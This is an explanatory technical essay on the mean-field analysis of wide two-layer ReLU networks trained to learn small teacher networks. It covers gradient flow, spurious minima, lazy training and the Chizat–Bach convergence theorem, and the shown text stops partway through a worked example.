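# Mean-field analysis of wide neural networks and the problem of learning finite-width teachers

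## What is a finite-width teacher, and what would it mean to learn one?

Mean-field analysis studies very wide neural networks by replacing their individual neurons with a continuous distribution and working out how training changes it, much as physicists describe a gas by its density instead of tracking each molecule. The best-known theorems hold for infinitely many neurons, but real networks have finitely many and learn from a limited number of examples in a limited number of steps. Theorists therefore need a test problem to check whether the theory still applies under these limits. In the usual test problem, which is artificial, a small fixed network (the teacher) produces the labels, and gradient descent trains a second, usually wider network (the student) to reproduce them.

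### Teacher and student

Both networks have one layer of neurons between input and output. Papers call such a network "two-layer", counting the layers of weights, or "one-hidden-layer", counting the layers of neurons. An input x consists of d numbers, and d is the input dimension. Neuron i has a weight vector wᵢ, also of d numbers. It computes the inner product wᵢ·x (multiply entry by entry, then add) and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum over its m neurons:

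f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

The student's width is m. The most common activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(z, 0), which gives zero when wᵢ·x is negative and wᵢ·x otherwise.

Many proofs hold the output weights aᵢ fixed and train only the wᵢ. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) sets every aᵢ to 1/m, which makes the output an average over neurons, and keeps every wᵢ at length one. Mean-field analysis needs the average because it still makes sense as m goes to infinity. With ReLU, σ(cz) = cσ(z) for positive c, so doubling wᵢ and halving aᵢ leaves the output unchanged. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a neuron by its direction, wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖, and its mass, aᵢ‖wᵢ‖.

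The teacher has the same form, with k neurons whose weights never change:

g(x) = b₁σ(v₁·x) + … + bₖσ(vₖ·x)

"Finite width" means that k is a fixed number, such as two or ten, that does not grow with the width of the student. One can picture the teacher as k fixed points in d-dimensional space and the student as m movable ones. Training uses the teacher's outputs but has no access to the points v₁, …, vₖ. Because g depends on x only through the k numbers vⱼ·x, it varies along at most k of the d directions, and much of the difficulty lies in finding those directions when d is large. Most theorems assume that the inputs are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution or uniformly from a sphere, so the inputs alone carry no information about those directions.

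### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

The squared loss measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's:

L = ½ E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

Here E is the average over the whole input distribution, and L is the population loss. In practice one has n labelled examples and can compute only the sample loss (also "empirical loss"), which averages the same quantity over those n examples. Theorists often analyse the population loss first and then bound the error that a finite sample adds.

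Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each weight vector a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, replacing wᵢ with wᵢ − η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ and η is the step size. As η shrinks to zero the jumps merge into continuous motion, which is gradient flow:

dwᵢ/dt = −aᵢ E[(f(x) − g(x)) σ′(wᵢ·x) x]

For ReLU, σ′ equals one on inputs that activate the neuron and zero elsewhere. The neuron's velocity is therefore an average of these inputs, each weighted by the student's current error on that input. The mean-field limit relies on the fact that every neuron follows this same rule and that the other neurons enter it only through their combined output f(x).

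Gradient flow runs in continuous time, but computers take discrete steps, so a theorem about the flow has to be converted into a bound on the number of steps. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues, 2023) does this for a problem in which the flow needs time of order log d. Over so short a time, gradient descent stays close to the flow if its step size is one over a polynomial in d, so the number of steps is also polynomial in d. A theorem that shows only that the flow eventually converges can't be converted this way, because it doesn't bound the time. In one-pass stochastic gradient descent, the scheme in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026), each step uses one fresh example, so the number of steps equals the number of samples.

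### What counts as polynomial

Learning a teacher consumes neurons, samples and training steps. A polynomial guarantee is a proof that all of these grow at most as a fixed power of d and of 1/ε, where ε is the loss one is aiming for. The alternative is usually exponential growth, and the gap opens quickly:

| Input dimension d | d³ | 2ᵈ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
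| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The proof in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) requires the student's starting neurons to come within some distance δ of every possible direction. In d-dimensional space, this takes on the order of (1/δ)^(d−1) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the required width grows exponentially with d. With δ = ½ and d = 100, the student needs about 6 × 10²⁹ neurons, even if the teacher has only two.

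The bounds must all hold at once, since it is easy to reduce one resource by using more of another. Mahankali and colleagues point to an earlier mean-field proof that needs only polynomially many steps but requires exponentially many neurons and artificial noise.

Whether a result counts as polynomial in d also depends on what is held fixed. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) proves recovery in polynomial time with a width exponential in r, the number of dimensions that the teacher's weight vectors span. Since r is at most k, this width does not grow with d when the teacher has a fixed number of neurons, and the result counts as polynomial in d. It would not if the number of neurons grew with d. A polynomial bound can also be too large to be practical, since d²⁰ exceeds 2ᵈ until d reaches about 144. The definition only separates computational requirements that grow faster than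 any polynomial from those that better proofs or algorithms might reduce.

### Matching the function and finding the neurons

"Learning the teacher" can mean recovering its function or recovering its neurons. Function recovery requires only that the loss fall to ε, so that the student's outputs agree with the teacher's on typical inputs. Neuron recovery requires that one or more student neurons with the right total mass lie near every teacher direction vⱼ, and that no significant neurons lie elsewhere. Neuron recovery implies function recovery because nearby neurons produce similar outputs.

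The converse fails, sometimes for trivial reasons. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the network's output, and neither does replacing a neuron with two copies of half its mass, so any sensible definition of neuron recovery has to allow for both. A more serious failure can occur if output weights may be negative, because two student neurons can then point in the same direction with opposite signs and cancel. Such a pair doesn't affect the loss, so it can point in any direction, including one that matches no teacher neuron. For this reason, *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) restricts the student to nonnegative output weights.

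ReLU allows a more thorough disguise. Since σ(z) = σ(−z) + z, and z = σ(z) − σ(−z), a teacher σ(v₁·x) + σ(v₂·x) equals

σ(−v₁·x) + σ(−v₂·x) + σ(u·x) − σ(−u·x), with u = v₁ + v₂

A student with these four neurons has exactly zero loss, but none of its neurons points along v₁ or v₂ unless v₁ and v₂ are parallel.

The mismatch between student and teacher neurons in these examples has to be constructed, but training can also produce one by itself. Mahankali and colleagues study a target that depends on a single direction q through an unknown polynomial of degree four, which need not be the student's own activation. The student's neurons end up with a range of directions that correlate with q but do not equal it, and together they reproduce the polynomial. The student has learned the function and has, in a sense, found q, but no single neuron points along q. A polynomial guarantee, as the term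 is used here, concerns recovery of the function. Recovery of the neurons is a stronger property, and it matters most to someone who wants to work out what the network has learned from its trained weights.

### Why a good network may exist and training still miss it

A student with at least k neurons can always represent the teacher by copying the teacher's neurons and setting any remaining output weights to zero. But gradient descent may not find these weights, because it only follows the local slope of the loss, and the loss is not convex in the weights. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so following the slope would be enough, and the loss midway between two points would never exceed the average of the losses at those points. The smallest case violates this condition. Suppose the teacher has two perpendicular neurons of length one, v₁ and v₂, and the student has two ReLU neurons with output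 weights of one. The loss is zero when the student's neurons are at (v₁, v₂) and when they are at (v₂, v₁), so convexity would require it to be zero halfway between these settings. There, both neurons are at (v₁ + v₂)/2, and the loss is ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09.

Gradient descent can still learn a teacher when the loss is not convex. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* that, for two teacher neurons at an angle of up to 90 degrees, any point where the slope is zero and both student neurons are nonzero is either a perfect solution or a saddle, a point from which some direction still leads down. When training starts from small weights, both student neurons first turn towards the line midway between the teacher neurons and stay near a saddle there for a while. From typical starts, they then separate, one to each teacher neuron.

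Larger teachers are harder to learn. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, gave a computer-assisted proof that when teacher and student both have between 6 and 20 neurons, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular, the population loss has spurious local minima, which are points with positive loss where no small change to the student's weights lowers the loss. Training does end up in them. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, followed the gradient-flow equations from 10,000 random starts for each size. With equal widths, 98.82% of runs reached zero loss at six neurons, 66.38% at ten and only 5.21% at twenty. Extra student neurons help a good deal. With a 19-neuron teacher, a 19-neuron student succeeded in 7.38% of runs and a 20-neuron student in 44.24%.

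For some teachers, no amount of extra width removes every spurious local minimum. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a teacher with three neurons in two dimensions whose loss has such a minimum at every student width from three upwards. Their theorem describes the shape of the loss, not how often a random start leads to that minimum, which might be hardly ever. So a guarantee for wide students has to follow the path of training and show that it avoids bad minima, since we cannot assume there are none.

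### Why theorists use teachers

When a network trained on photographs stalls at a high loss, it is hard to tell whether the network is too small to represent the right answer, there is too little data, or training is stuck. Using a teacher rules out the first cause, because a zero-loss student of known size exists. Using the population loss rules out the second, so the stall must be a failure of training. *Optimization Dynamics in Mildly Overparametrized Models* (Zhou, 2024) gives this as a reason for the set-up. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what a network can express from what it can learn.

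In their experiments, teachers of the same size differed greatly in how hard they were to learn. Students succeeded most often when the teacher's weight vectors pointed in widely different directions and, in almost all settings, least often when the vectors lay within a narrow cone. Anyone stating a theorem about "a teacher with k neurons" therefore has to specify which teachers it covers, and a proof for perpendicular weight vectors, the usual assumption, may not extend to vectors that lie close together. A larger limitation is that nobody supposes the labels in real data come from a small network with Gaussian inputs, but a theory that cannot handle this simple case is unlikely to explain messier ones.

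The central question is then whether a polynomially wide student, trained by ordinary gradient descent from random weights, can provably learn a teacher with a few neurons. A fair amount of existing work analyses modified algorithms instead. Mahankali and colleagues list proofs for algorithms that take one very large step and then train only the output weights, change the gradient clipping sharply between stages, or add regularisers built for the purpose. These algorithms are legitimate, but proofs about them do not explain why ordinary gradient descent works. Requiring random initial weights also excludes "local" convergence theorems, in which the student starts close to the answer.

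Glasgow and colleagues described the class of functions that mean-field training can learn with polynomial computation as "largely unknown", apart from targets that the dynamics reach in a time of order log d or less. Computational hardness results also limit what any algorithm can do with certain teachers, so some teachers may not be efficiently learnable by any method.

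## What does training look like when the network is infinitely wide?

All the neurons obey the same rule of motion, so we can track their density in weight space instead of each weight vector. In the mean-field limit, where the width goes to infinity, random fluctuations in the density vanish and the density follows a deterministic equation.

### From a list of neurons to a distribution

The derivation starts from a network whose output is an average over neurons:

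f(x) = (1/m) [σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(wₘ·x)]

The order of the neurons makes no difference, so the output depends only on their empirical distribution ρ, which puts mass 1/m at each wᵢ. In terms of ρ, the output is

f_ρ(x) = ∫ σ(w·x) ρ(dw)

This integral is defined for any probability distribution, whether it consists of m points or is continuous. A teacher with positive output weights that add up to one has the same form. Its distribution, ρ*, puts mass bⱼ at each vⱼ, and it is an atomic measure because all its mass is on finitely many points. If training also changes the output weights, each neuron becomes a pair (a, w) that contributes aσ(w·x), and the distribution is over d + 1 dimensions instead of d. The steps below stay the same.

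### The pull of the teacher and the repulsion between students

Take a small fraction ε of the mass evenly from the whole distribution and place it at a point w. To first order in ε, the loss changes by ε times the following quantity, apart from a constant that is the same for every w:

U(w; ρ) = E[(f_ρ(x) − g(x)) σ(w·x)]

U is the first variation of the loss. It is high where a neuron would respond strongly to inputs on which the student's output is already too large. Each neuron moves downhill on U, with velocity

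v(w; ρ) = −∇U(w; ρ) = −E[(f_ρ(x) − g(x)) σ′(w·x) x]

This is the gradient flow of the previous section with aᵢ = 1/m, but without the factor 1/m. Each neuron contributes only 1/m of the output, so its gradient shrinks as the network widens. Theorists speed up time by a factor of m so that the neurons still move when the network is infinitely wide.

Multiplying out the product inside U separates the influence of the other students from that of the teacher:

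U(w; ρ) = ∫ K(w, w′) ρ(dw′) − ∫ K(w, w′) ρ*(dw′), with K(w, w′) = E[σ(w·x) σ(w′·x)]

K measures how similarly two neurons respond. For ReLU neurons of length one at an angle θ, with Gaussian inputs, it equals [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/2π. This is ½ when the neurons coincide, about 0.16 when they are perpendicular and zero when they point in opposite directions. Moving downhill on U therefore turns a student neuron towards the teacher's neurons and away from the other student neurons. Glasgow and Bruna (2026) write the velocity in this form in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* and point out that training then minimises the kernel mean discrepancy, a standard distance, between ρ and ρ*.

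The attraction and the repulsion follow the same law, so they can cancel exactly. Suppose the teacher has two neurons, each with mass ½. Once half of the student's mass has gathered at v₁, its repulsion cancels the pull of v₁, and the remaining neurons feel only v₂. This is how the students can divide themselves among the teacher's neurons without all crowding onto one. (If the output weights can be negative, students whose output weights have opposite signs attract each other.)

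At the start of training, the net repulsion between student neurons is often negligible. If they are spread uniformly over the sphere, their pushes on any one neuron cancel by symmetry, leaving only the teacher's pull. In high dimension, a random neuron is nearly perpendicular to both v₁ and v₂, and they pull it almost equally, so it turns towards the line midway between them. Li and colleagues found the same first phase in student networks with only two neurons.

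### The equation for the whole distribution

Neurons move, but none appear or vanish. In one dimension, the mass between two points p and q can therefore change only when neurons cross p or q, and it grows at the rate ρ(p)v(p) − ρ(q)v(q). In any number of dimensions, the same bookkeeping gives the continuity equation:

∂ρₜ/∂t = −∇·(ρₜ v(w; ρₜ)) = ∇·(ρₜ ∇U(w; ρₜ))

Here ∇· is the divergence, which measures the net outflow from a point. The equation is nonlinear because the velocity depends on ρₜ itself.

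A finite network trained by gradient flow also satisfies this equation exactly. To see this, take any smooth function χ(w) and average it over the m neurons. By the chain rule, the average changes at the rate

(1/m) [∇χ(w₁)·v(w₁; ρ) + … + ∇χ(wₘ)·v(wₘ; ρ)]

and one gets the same expression by multiplying the continuity equation by χ and integrating. So the finite and infinite networks differ only in where they start. The infinite network starts from a distribution ρ₀, and the finite one from m random points drawn from it. By the law of large numbers, those points fill out ρ₀ as m grows. A limit theorem then has to show that nearby starting distributions lead to nearby paths over any fixed stretch of time.

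The infinite-width limit can be much simpler to analyse than the finite network. If the inputs are Gaussian and ρ₀ is the same in all directions, the distribution of neurons keeps every symmetry of the problem throughout training. These symmetries include rotations that leave the teacher's k directions fixed, so one needs to track only k + 1 numbers per neuron instead of d: its overlaps with those directions and the length of its remaining component. A finite set of neurons can't have this symmetry, because rotating it gives a different set.

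### Where the equation came from

The idea of training a distribution slightly predates the limit theorems. In *Stochastic Particle Gradient Descent for Infinite Ensembles*, Nitanda and Suzuki (2017) studied classifiers that average over a probability distribution of simpler classifiers. Their algorithm improves the distribution by repeatedly shifting its mass a small distance, and one practical version reduces to ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a finite set of classifiers. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, if the algorithm can no longer improve a distribution with a continuous density, that distribution is optimal among distributions on the same region, although a better one may exist elsewhere.

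Four papers derived the infinite-width limit in 2018. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, 2018) proved it for one-pass stochastic gradient descent and gave an explicit error bound. Over a fixed training time, the gap between a network of m neurons and the limit shrinks like 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, if the step size shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. Their theorem assumes a bounded activation function, which rules out ReLU, but the limiting equation also predicted their ReLU simulations well. In another experiment, with 800 neurons and 40 input dimensions, histograms of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors closely followed the predicted curves during training.

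Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, also studied stochastic gradient descent. Unlike Mei and colleagues, they did not assume that the gradients are bounded, though they too needed a smooth, bounded activation. They proved convergence to the limit but gave no rate. They also proved propagation of chaos, which means that as the width grows, any fixed number of neurons become statistically independent, even though all neurons interact through the output. When they trained networks on images of handwritten digits, the distributions of trained weights at widths of 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 were nearly identical.

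*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) studies gradient flow for a broad class of convex losses, not only the squared loss. It shows that if the starting points approach ρ₀, the whole path of the finite network approaches the unique solution that starts from ρ₀. This result doesn't give a rate of convergence either, and the paper uses it mainly as a step towards a theorem on global convergence.

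Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, derived the same limit and also described the fluctuations around it. The difference between the finite and infinite networks' outputs, multiplied by √m, approaches a Gaussian process, and they gave an equation for this process. They calculated the limit without proving every step.

### Convex in the distribution, though not in the weights

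The loss is convex in the distribution ρ, although it is generally not convex in the weights. The output f_ρ is linear in ρ, so the mixture (1 − s)ρ + sρ′ has output (1 − s)f_ρ + s f_ρ′. Since the squared error is convex in the output, the loss is convex in ρ.

In the two-neuron example from the previous section, averaging the weights of the perfect students (v₁, v₂) and (v₂, v₁) gave a student that no longer fit the teacher. But the two students are identical as distributions, since each has half its mass at v₁ and half at v₂. Averaging the distributions therefore gives the same distribution, and the loss stays at zero.

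The same holds for solutions that really are different. The previous section gave a student that reproduces two ReLU neurons without having a neuron along either of them. Mixing its distribution with the teacher's gives another perfect solution, because both components already produce the right output. (This student has a negative output weight, so here the distribution is over pairs (a, w).)

### Why convexity does not guarantee convergence

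Although the loss is convex in the distribution of neurons, training isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest loss. Convexity describes how the loss behaves along straight lines between distributions. Following such a line removes mass from one place and adds it in another, however far away. Gradient flow can't do this, because it moves neurons continuously. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to the particles of a gas. While the gas occupies two separate regions, the amount in each stays constant, even if moving some of it across would lower the loss.

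The mathematical name for this restricted descent is Wasserstein gradient flow. The squared Wasserstein distance W₂(ρ, ρ′)² is the cost of the cheapest way to rearrange ρ into ρ′, where moving mass ε over a distance D costs εD². Over a short time τ, training moves from ρₜ approximately to the distribution ρ that minimises

L(ρ) + W₂(ρ, ρₜ)² / (2τ)

Suppose that moving mass ε a distance D would lower the loss by cε. The penalty for the move is εD²/(2τ), so it is worthwhile only if D² is less than 2cτ. As τ shrinks to zero, the penalty for a jump of any fixed length eventually exceeds the reduction in loss, so only small local movements remain.

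The two-neuron teacher shows the difference. If the students' lengths are fixed at one and they all start at u, the unit vector midway between v₁ and v₂, none of them move, even though the loss is about 0.037. The teacher's pulls towards v₁ and v₂ cancel, and students in the same place don't turn one another. Mixing in a share s of the teacher's distribution would multiply the loss by (1 − s)², so the loss falls from the start along the straight line towards the solution. The first variation U is also higher at u (about 0.122) than at v₁ and v₂ (0.048), which means the students are in the wrong place. But their velocity depends on the slope of U at u, which is zero.

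Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden explain in general terms how training can stop without reaching a global minimum. Training stops when U is flat at every point where there are neurons. For a global minimum, U must also take its lowest value over all of weight space at those points. The loss never rises, because it falls at a rate equal to the neurons' average squared speed, but it can still level off above its global minimum.

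The standstill at u is fragile because neurons with even a slight spread around u drift apart, but other failures are more robust. Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons to tell apart two Gaussian clouds with the same centre and different spreads, using an activation function that first falls and then rises. Of two runs that differed only in the size of the initial weights, one ended with a low loss and the other with a high loss. The mean-field equation predicted both outcomes, so the failure also occurs in the infinite-width limit, and adding neurons would not fix it. Proofs of global convergence therefore need further assumptions, mainly about how widely the initial neurons are spread.

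### The lazy regime

A different infinite-width limit does give fast convergence, but for a reason that has little to do with finding the teacher. It arises when one divides the sum over neurons by √m instead of m:

f(x) = (1/√m) [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)]

The output weights aᵢ are typically random signs here, which keeps the initial output at a moderate size. Suppose each neuron shifts by δ in a direction that reduces the error. With the factor 1/m, the output changes by about δ, so correcting a sizeable error takes a sizeable movement. With 1/√m, the m contributions add up to about √m·δ, so a movement of order 1/√m is enough. For 10,000 neurons, that is about 0.01, ignoring constants that depend on the problem. Over such a short distance, a smooth activation function is almost a straight line, and its curvature changes the output by only about √m·δ², or 1/√m. The network therefore behaves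 like a model that is linear in its weights.

This is called lazy training, a name from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018), which showed that it comes from the scale of the model and not from width as such. A network of moderate width also becomes lazy if its initial weights are large enough and its initial output is close to zero. For two-layer networks with a general factor α(m) in front of the sum, training becomes lazy whenever mα(m) goes to infinity. The mean-field choice α(m) = 1/m is the borderline case, where training is not lazy.

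The two regimes are easiest to compare through the output. When only the wᵢ are trained, gradient flow on the population loss changes the output, in either scaling, according to

df(x)/dt = −E[M(x, x′) (f(x′) − g(x′))]

where the average is over x′. M is a kernel, a function that determines how much an error on input x′ changes the output on input x. For ReLU it equals x·x′ times the share of neurons that are active on both inputs. In the mean-field limit, neurons turn during training, so this share changes and the kernel adapts to the teacher. In the lazy limit they hardly turn at all. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel of an infinitely wide network then stays constant throughout training, and the regime is often called the neural tangent kernel regime after their paper.

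A fixed kernel makes the analysis much easier. On a finite training set, the errors obey a linear equation and shrink exponentially if the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs is positive definite. But a fixed kernel can't adapt to the teacher's directions. If the initial weights are Gaussian, the share of neurons active on both x and x′ is (π − θ)/2π, where θ is now the angle between the two inputs. The kernel therefore has no preferred direction in input space, before or after training.

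Lazy neurons don't find the teacher's k directions either. In 100 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has an overlap of about 0.1 with v₁, and a lazy neuron that moves by 0.01 ends up with almost the same overlap. The network can reach zero training loss by combining a very large number of random features, so zero training loss isn't evidence that the student has found the teacher's directions. For the population loss, Chizat and colleagues proved only that a lazy network of finite width converges to a local minimum, which in general is not the global one. Adding neurons may eventually bring this loss to zero, but they warned that this could be unreasonably slow in high dimension.

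The paper's experiments with a three-neuron teacher fit this account. In two dimensions, with 15 training examples and 20 student neurons, both lazy and non-lazy training brought the training loss close to zero, but the student's neurons lined up with the teacher's only in the non-lazy run. In 100 dimensions, students with the 1/√m factor generalised poorly as they became wider, while the test loss of students with the 1/m factor stayed close to zero.

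The gap was also large on real images. VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, classified 89.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while its lazy version classified 61.7% correctly. But part of this gap arose because the linearised problem was badly conditioned and gradient descent made slow progress on it, so the lazy version got only 61.0% of its training images right. The experiments with small teachers are cleaner evidence because the lazy student fitted its training data there and still failed to generalise.

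### The error from having finitely many neurons

The mean-field limit would be of little use if a network needed an astronomical number of neurons to resemble it. Before training starts, at least, it doesn't. Draw m neurons independently from a distribution ρ. The mean squared difference between their output and f_ρ is, on average,

(1/m) [∫ K(w, w) ρ(dw) − E f_ρ(x)²]

For ReLU neurons spread uniformly over the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, the first term in the brackets is 0.5 and the second is about 0.16, so the error is about 0.34/m. With 1,000 neurons the error is 0.00034, compared with a mean squared output of 0.16. The error is almost the same in 1,000 dimensions. Sampling needs far fewer neurons than covering every direction, which takes exponentially many, because the sample only has to reproduce an average over the distribution. Most directions can be left without a neuron nearby.

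Mei and colleagues proved a similar bound for the best achievable loss. Under mild conditions, m neurons can reach a loss within a constant divided by m of the lowest loss over all distributions. This bound guarantees that a good finite network exists, but not that training finds it.

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, in *Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow NNs beyond Logarithmic time*, distinguish sampling neurons after training ("evolve, then sample") from sampling them before ("sample, then evolve"). If one could train the infinite network up to time t and then draw m neurons from ρₜ, the error would still be of order 1/m. In real training, the neurons are drawn once, at the start, and each then moves in response to an output that already contains the sampling error. These movements change the output again, so the gap between the finite and infinite networks can grow as training goes on.

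## Does the infinitely wide network reach the lowest possible loss?

Convexity alone does not guarantee that training an infinitely wide network reaches the lowest possible loss. Chizat and Bach found conditions under which the distribution of neurons, if it converges, converges to a global minimum.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem concerns networks in which training changes both the output weight a and the weight vector w of each neuron, so ρ is a distribution over pairs (a, w). Its conclusion depends mainly on two conditions.

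The network must be homogeneous. In the version closest to ReLU networks, multiplying a and w by the same positive number c must multiply the neuron's contribution to the output by c². A ReLU neuron meets this condition because caσ(cw·x) = c²aσ(w·x). A neuron's contribution can therefore increase as its weights get larger, even if their direction stays the same.

The initial neurons must also cover all directions. Formally, ρ₀ must lie within some radius r_b of the origin, and its support (the region where it has neurons) must separate a small sphere of radius r_a from the sphere of radius r_b, meaning that every continuous path between them hits the support. Neurons spread uniformly over a sphere in (a, w)-space meet this condition, but a finite set of neurons never does, because a path can go around them.

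The loss must also be convex and smooth in the network's output, as the squared loss is, and a neuron's contribution must be differentiable in its weights. A "Sard-type" condition, explained below, rules out certain irregular landscapes. Under these assumptions, if ρₜ converges in Wasserstein distance to some ρ_∞, then no distribution has a lower loss than ρ_∞. The loss of a finite network approaches this same minimum as width and training time go to infinity, in either order, provided the distribution of its initial neurons approaches ρ₀ as the width grows.

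Chizat and Bach also proved a version for bounded activations such as the sigmoid. In this version, only the output weight a needs to scale, and the neurons can start with a = 0 and weight vectors spread over the whole space.

### Why the flow cannot settle at a bad point

The first variation U from the previous section, which tells each neuron which way is downhill, now takes the form

U(a, w; ρ) = a h(w), with h(w) = E[(f_ρ(x) − g(x)) σ(w·x)]

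If h(w) is nonzero, adding a neuron at w with an output weight of the opposite sign would reduce the loss. For example, when h(w) is negative, the student's output is too low on the inputs that activate the neuron, and a positive output weight raises it. A distribution is therefore optimal exactly when h is zero everywhere. With a finite-width teacher, the loss is then zero, because f and g are both combinations of functions σ(w·x). If the error f − g is uncorrelated with all of these functions, it is also uncorrelated with itself, so E[(f − g)²] = 0.

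At a stationary point that is not optimal, U is zero at every neuron but negative somewhere else. In the standstill from the previous section, for example, all the student's neurons lie along u, midway between two perpendicular teacher neurons of mass ½ each. If the student's neurons can also change length, their lowest loss along u is about 0.022, reached when together they produce 0.755σ(u·x). They are still stuck there, because h(u) = 0 and the teacher's pulls cancel. But h(v₁) is about −0.044, so adding a neuron along v₁ with a positive output weight would lower the loss.

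Such a neuron also grows. Under gradient flow, the squared size of any ReLU neuron changes at the rate

d(a² + |w|²)/dt = −4U(a, w; ρ)

and U is itself proportional to the squared size. Where U is negative, growth is therefore exponential. In the example, a neuron along v₁ with a = |w| doubles its contribution to the output in about eight units of time or less, as long as the others have hardly moved.

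The proof derives a contradiction from this. Suppose that ρₜ converges to a non-optimal ρ_∞, and consider the region of directions where U, for a neuron of unit size, is below some negative level −η. Neurons turn downhill on U, so they cannot leave this region if U has a nonzero slope everywhere on its boundary. The Sard-type condition guarantees that such a level exists. Once ρₜ is close enough to ρ_∞, U barely changes, so neurons still cannot leave the region. If there are any neurons inside it, they grow exponentially for as long as ρₜ stays close to ρ_∞, so ρₜ cannot converge to ρ_∞.

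It remains to show that there are neurons in the directions that would lower the loss. A neuron's speed is at most proportional to its distance from the origin, so no neuron can reach the origin in finite time. Training stretches and bends the initial shell of neurons continuously, but it can't tear the shell or pull it across the origin. So at every finite time there are neurons near every direction, including the ones that would lower the loss.

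The theorem is compatible with Zimmermann and colleagues' teacher, for which extra width never removes every spurious local minimum, because a network of any finite width can lack neurons in the directions that matter, while the infinite network always has some there.

### What "if it converges" leaves open

The loss never rises during gradient flow and cannot fall below zero, so it always converges to some value, but the neurons need not converge. They might keep moving through a region where the loss is nearly flat, or some of them might grow without limit while their contributions cancel. The escape argument shows only that the flow eventually leaves the neighbourhood of a given bad point. It doesn't rule out the flow returning there or moving to another bad point.

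Chizat and Bach expect the flow to converge, at least when it stays in a bounded region, but they could not prove it. Even in a bounded region, a gradient flow can in principle keep moving forever without converging. The usual way to rule this out is a Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat a function can be near its stationary points, but they knew of no general result of this kind for their setting. They did weaken the assumption that the flow converges, requiring only that the distribution of neuron directions converges, with each neuron weighted by its squared size. Adding noise to the neurons' motion can force convergence, but it also changes the algorithm.

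### Why the proof gives no rate

The theorem guarantees that some neurons lie in the escape region, but not how many. Training may have stretched the shell so thin there that the region holds only a tiny share of the neurons. This hardly matters for an infinite network, because growth is exponential and a share ε needs only about log₂(1/ε) doublings to become significant. But a finite network needs roughly 1/ε neurons to have even one in the region on average.

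In the two-neuron example, the share is large because a random weight vector in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to both teacher neurons. There h is about −0.039, so almost any neuron with a positive output weight is in the escape region. Suppose instead that the escape region contained only directions within 45 degrees of some unknown direction. In 100 dimensions, a random direction would fall there with probability about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷. The infinite network would need about 54 doublings, or about 400 units of time at the rate in the example, while a finite network would need more than 10¹⁶ neurons to have one in that region.

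Glasgow and colleagues sketch a learning problem in which this difference matters. The teacher is a single neuron with information exponent k above 2. This exponent is the lowest degree at which the target correlates with a polynomial of one input direction, and when it is high, a random neuron initially receives almost no gradient. The activation is homogeneous and the neurons may grow. With k = 4 and d = 10,000, a typical neuron starts with an overlap of about 0.01 with the teacher, and a share of roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, starts with an overlap above 0.1. Ignoring constants, an infinite network can learn in a time of order 100 by amplifying these few neurons, whereas a network of polynomial width has no such neurons and needs a time of order 10,000.

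The statement about finite networks has the same problem. Its proof first fixes a time t₀ by which the infinite network's loss is within ε/2 of the minimum, and then a width m₀ large enough that the finite network's loss at t₀ is within ε/2 of the infinite network's. Since the loss never rises, the finite network's loss stays within ε of the minimum from then on. But the theorem gives no formula for t₀, and therefore none for m₀, which depends on t₀.

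In simulations, the required widths were small. With a four-neuron ReLU teacher in two dimensions, Chizat and Bach's student failed to reach the lowest loss with five neurons but reached it with 10 and with 100. In 100 dimensions, with a 20-neuron teacher, a student with slightly more neurons than the teacher was enough. These results are encouraging, but they come from randomly drawn teachers, so they do not establish a width that is enough for every teacher.

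### A case where neurons cover all directions and still get stuck

Glasgow and colleagues' main results are for a network that violates the homogeneity condition. Every neuron has length one and a fixed, positive output weight, so none can grow, shrink or change sign. When they apply their theory to a teacher with a single neuron w*, they require the activation to be even (σ(−z) = σ(z)). They note that otherwise half the neurons may get stuck where w·w* is negative, and the loss may not reach zero.

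The odd activation σ(z) = z³ − 3z makes the difficulty easy to see. Write α for the overlap w·w*. With Gaussian inputs and neurons spread evenly over the sphere, the student's output is zero at the start, and each neuron's overlap changes at the rate

dα/dt = 18α²(1 − α²)

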